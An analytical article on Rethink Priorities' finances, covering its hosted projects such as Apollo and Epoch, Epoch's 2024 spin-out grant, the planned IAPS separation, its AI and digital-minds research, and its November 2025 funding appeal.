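In 2024 RP spent more on the projects it hosts than on all its own programmes combined. Its return for that year reports hosted projects as "Special Projects", which made up $9.66M of $15.91M in programme spending, or 61%. A year earlier the share was about a third ($3.4M of $10.28M). Much of the jump came from a single grant transferring money to Epoch's new charity. If all grants to other organisations are excluded, hosted projects cost $6.58M in 2024, which is still 53% of the remaining programme spending and almost twice the 2023 amount.

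RP supported ten projects that year, which had 39 staff between them at the end of it. In a note to its 2024 accounts, Rethink Priorities broke down the $6.56M in restricted funds that it held for hosted projects:

| Project | What it does | Restricted funds, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Tests AI models for dangerous behaviour | $1.94M |
| Consultants for Impact | Helps consultants move into high-impact jobs | $1.57M |
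| Epoch | Studies trends in AI | $1.36M |
| Vista Institute for AI Policy | Runs courses and workshops on AI law and policy | $0.77M |
| Global Challenges Project | Teaches students about risks from AI and biology | $0.50M |
| Three smaller projects | Insect welfare and forecasting | $0.41M |

Apollo, Epoch and Vista together held $4.07M, about 2.7 times the $1.50M RP held for its own AI governance work. Only Vista works mainly on law and policy, so most of the $4.07M was for broader AI research.

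Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, was the best-paid person in the 2024 return, at $207,277, followed by Charlotte Stix, Apollo's head of AI governance, at $183,214. Davis, RP's chief executive, received $145,988. One-off payments explain part of the difference. Besiroglu's total includes a $62,860 signing bonus, and Stix's includes $21,369 to reimburse medical expenses. Besiroglu's base pay was slightly lower than Davis's.

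In RP's November fundraising post, Davis forecast that hosted projects would spend $7.70M in 2025. Newer projects included Truthful AI, which studies deception in language models, and the Centre for AI Security and Access, which works on sharing AI widely without weakening its security. Supporting the projects cost RP about $650,000, and Davis wrote that their fees make the programme self-financing. But according to a footnote, RP's separate budget for core operations includes "some additional support" for Special Projects, so the fees may not cover everything.

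### Epoch's exit

In 2024, RP recorded a grant of $3,080,000 to Epoch Artificial Intelligence, a San Francisco charity with its own tax-exempt status. The stated purpose was "research".

RP had probably not paid any of it by the end of the year. It paid out $422,144 in grants during 2024 and still owed $3,103,764 in December. Even if all the cash had gone to Epoch, RP would still have owed it $2.66M. RP's grants to everyone else came to about $446,000, close to the amount it paid out, so the cash probably went to them.

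The $1.36M in the table above is separate from this grant. RP was therefore holding between $4.0M and $4.4M for Epoch at the end of 2024, almost a quarter of its cash. RP counted the unpaid grant as a debt and the $1.36M as part of its own net assets. It did not explain why it treated them differently. It may have expected to keep paying some of Epoch's costs in 2025, or some funders may not yet have agreed to move their grants.

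The grant makes RP's growth in 2024 look faster than it was:

| | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $14.33M | $20.38M | +42% |
| Expenses without the Epoch grant | $14.33M | $17.30M | +21% |

It also reduced the surplus from $3.30M to $0.22M. The same $3.08M will count as spending again when Epoch uses it, so a total of what charities spend on AI research could include it twice.

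RP's filings don't include a reason or a date for the move. RP listed Epoch among the projects it sponsored or incubated in 2024, and it paid Epoch's chief executive, Jaime Sevilla, $133,489 that year. In the return, RP marked several of its former executives as having worked only part of the year, but not Sevilla or Besiroglu, which suggests that both were on its payroll until December. By November 2025, Epoch was no longer among the hosted projects that Davis described. Epoch's staff therefore probably left RP during 2025, after the new charity was formed.

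### The contracts with the AI Security Institute

RP had $357,351 of contracts with the UK's AI Security Institute, but it is unclear which of them paid the other. In its tax return, RP wrote that it "has various service contracts with" the institute and labelled the amount "contract payments", which could refer to payments in either direction. A note in the audited accounts describes the sum as "paid to the entity", which, read literally, means that RP paid the institute.

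However, RP was also required to list its highest-paid contractors above $100,000 in the return. It listed only two, and the institute was not one of them, which would be odd if RP had bought $357,351 of services from it.

If the institute was the customer, hosted projects may well have done the work, since they earned $960,504 in fees in 2024, half of RP's total. The global health team earned $793,977, and all of RP's other programmes, including IAPS, earned only about $155,000 combined. But this reasoning fails if the wording in the audited accounts is right.

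### Whether IAPS is a separate charity

RP's documents classify IAPS in different ways. The 2024 accounts list money for AI governance under RP's core programmes, and the tax return lists IAPS separately from Special Projects. In a post a year later, Davis named IAPS as one of the projects that Special Projects supports. In a footnote to that post, however, RP counted IAPS's publications among its own and excluded those of its special projects.

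Davis also announced that IAPS would "spin off into a fully separate entity in 2026". When a reader asked why, RP answered that both organisations thought they could achieve more apart, partly because they needed different operational support.

In April 2026 IAPS still named RP as its fiscal sponsor on its governance page. In November 2026 the IAPS home page described IAPS as a "nonpartisan think tank" and mentioned neither RP nor IAPS's legal form. The separation may have happened between those dates, as planned, but there is no firm evidence that it did. "Spin-out" fairly describes the change in IAPS's name and its place in RP's budget, but as of April 2026 IAPS was not yet legally separate from RP.

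When IAPS leaves, RP will presumably record the money that goes with it as a grant, as it did for Epoch, and RP's expenses will rise that year. If RP files on its usual schedule, its return covering 2026 would appear in autumn 2027.

RP will also have to fund its operations without IAPS's contribution. IAPS's share of management costs was roughly $0.7M to $1.3M in 2024, depending on the size of the hosted projects' share. RP can cut some of this spending once it has fewer staff to support, but probably not all of it. Davis wrote that preparing for the exit had already put extra demands on the operations team.

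### The AI work that stayed at RP

Most of RP's remaining AI work is about public opinion and "digital minds", meaning AI systems that might be conscious. The Worldview Investigations team built a model that combines several theories of consciousness to assess AI systems, and estimated how many digital minds might exist by 2050. It also planned to measure how willing AI systems are to take risks, and whether that changes with context. According to its *2025 results*, RP used unrestricted gifts to start its work on digital consciousness.

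With support from Open Philanthropy, the surveys team studied the use of large language models among the public, workers in affected industries and heavy users. The two teams cost $641,588 and $432,942 in 2024, before management costs, but those sums also cover subjects other than AI.

Little of this is AI governance. One exception is a proposed $130,000 study of the policy and social implications of digital consciousness, including whether conscious AI systems would need individual rights, welfare protections like those for animals, or new laws.

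In November 2025 RP also announced plans for a new AI Strategy team, which would look for gaps in AI safety and governance work, advise funders and governments, and possibly help start new organisations. A reader asked why RP was rebuilding something it had just spun out. RP replied that IAPS concentrates on policy in Washington, which leaves plenty of other work, and that RP might be better placed to incubate new groups and explore new lines of research.

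The existential security team's failed search for outside founders in 2023 gives some reason to doubt this. RP has since gained more experience hosting other people's projects, but handling payroll and hiring for an existing group is different from finding a good idea and someone to lead it.

The new team had only $15,000 in hand when RP announced it, and expected to spend $25,000 in 2025. RP asked for $270,000 to employ two researchers for a year, or $525,000 for four. The larger sum is less than a quarter of what IAPS spent directly in 2024, and comes to about $131,000 per researcher. RP quoted $174,000 per researcher in 2023, and the figure is probably lower now because RP asks for operations money separately.

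### The November 2025 appeal

RP's $7.5M core budget for 2026 assumed no growth and was close to its recent spending on the same work. Subtracting Special Projects and an estimated $3.0M to $3.6M for IAPS from RP's 2024 expenses leaves $7.1M to $7.7M.

Davis wrote that RP could use at least $9.3M. This can look like a larger version of the $7.5M budget, but the appeal's table gives it as room for more funding, on top of money RP already held:

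| Area | Held at end of September 2025 | Expected 2025 spending | Room for more funding through 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | $1.27M | $1.04M | $1.79M |
| Animal welfare | $1.41M | $1.60M | $2.19M |
| Worldview Investigations | $0.45M | $0.83M | $2.00M |
| Surveys | $0.22M | $0.36M | $0.31M |
| AI Strategy | $0.02M | $0.03M | $0.53M |
| Core operations | $1.59M | $1.92M | $2.50M |
| Total | $4.94M | $5.75M | $9.30M |

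The table leaves out the fundraising team, the Special Projects team and a new cross-cutting research team, which partly explains why its spending total is below $7.5M.

As in earlier years, much of the request was for reserves, and the target was still at least 12 months of spending in every area. To keep these areas spending at their 2025 rate through the end of 2026 and still have a full year's reserve at that point, RP would have needed about $8.0M more. By that rough calculation, about $1.3M of the $9.3M was for growth. RP did not publish its method, and the same calculation does not reproduce every row, so the split for any one area could be quite different.

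Worldview Investigations had the most ambitious plans relative to its size. Rethink Priorities' *2026 Funding Opportunities* (2025), a summary of the appeal, also puts the team's room for more funding at $2M, more than twice its expected 2025 spending. The largest project, at $825,000, was for comparing causes with one another, not for AI.

RP again said that it valued unrestricted money most. It aimed to hold about three months of unrestricted funds, or roughly $1.9M on a $7.5M budget. At the end of 2024 it had $4.66M, well above that target. RP may have used much of the money during 2025, since Hannah Tookey, who works on its animal welfare programme, told a reader that the unrestricted pool was "very limited". The 2025 accounts should show whether it shrank.

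### Giving to AI governance through RP

An unrestricted gift to RP is a poor way to support AI governance. RP has a rule against passing such gifts on to hosted projects, which seems to cover IAPS, and its 2025 appeal made RP's own AI governance work a low priority for unrestricted money. RP wrote that $250,000 would strengthen operations such as finance and hiring, and that $1M would also allow new exploratory research, such as work on digital minds. The AI Strategy team appears only in the plans for $2.5M.

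As long as RP sponsors IAPS, a gift to IAPS is legally a gift to RP that the donor has restricted to IAPS. If IAPS separated from RP, donors would give to it directly or through whatever new arrangement it had. Donors can also direct a gift to a hosted project such as Vista, or restrict it to the AI Strategy team.

The rule on unrestricted gifts does have one advantage for donors to IAPS, which is that RP should have no unrestricted money there to move elsewhere when they give. A reader made the same argument about insects and shrimp, and was more willing to give as a result, after Tookey explained that RP did not plan to spend unrestricted funds on projects specific to invertebrates. A large foundation could still reduce its own grant because other donors have stepped in, which is a bigger concern for an institute that gets most of its money from foundations.

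RP's new fundraising in 2026 was less focused on its own research. On 20 May, RP announced the Cross-Cause Fund, which distributes donations among causes using RP's model for comparing them. Donors do not choose the causes, so they cannot use the fund to support AI governance in particular. If the donations pass through RP's accounts, they will raise its reported revenue and its grants to others.

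Rethink Priorities also helped organise a seven-day fellowship on digital minds with the University of Cambridge that August. By October it had published an estimate that five wild animal welfare groups, including its own animal department, could use $3.16M to $8.23M more in 2027. It had not yet posted a general appeal for 2027, but its earlier appeals had usually come out in November.
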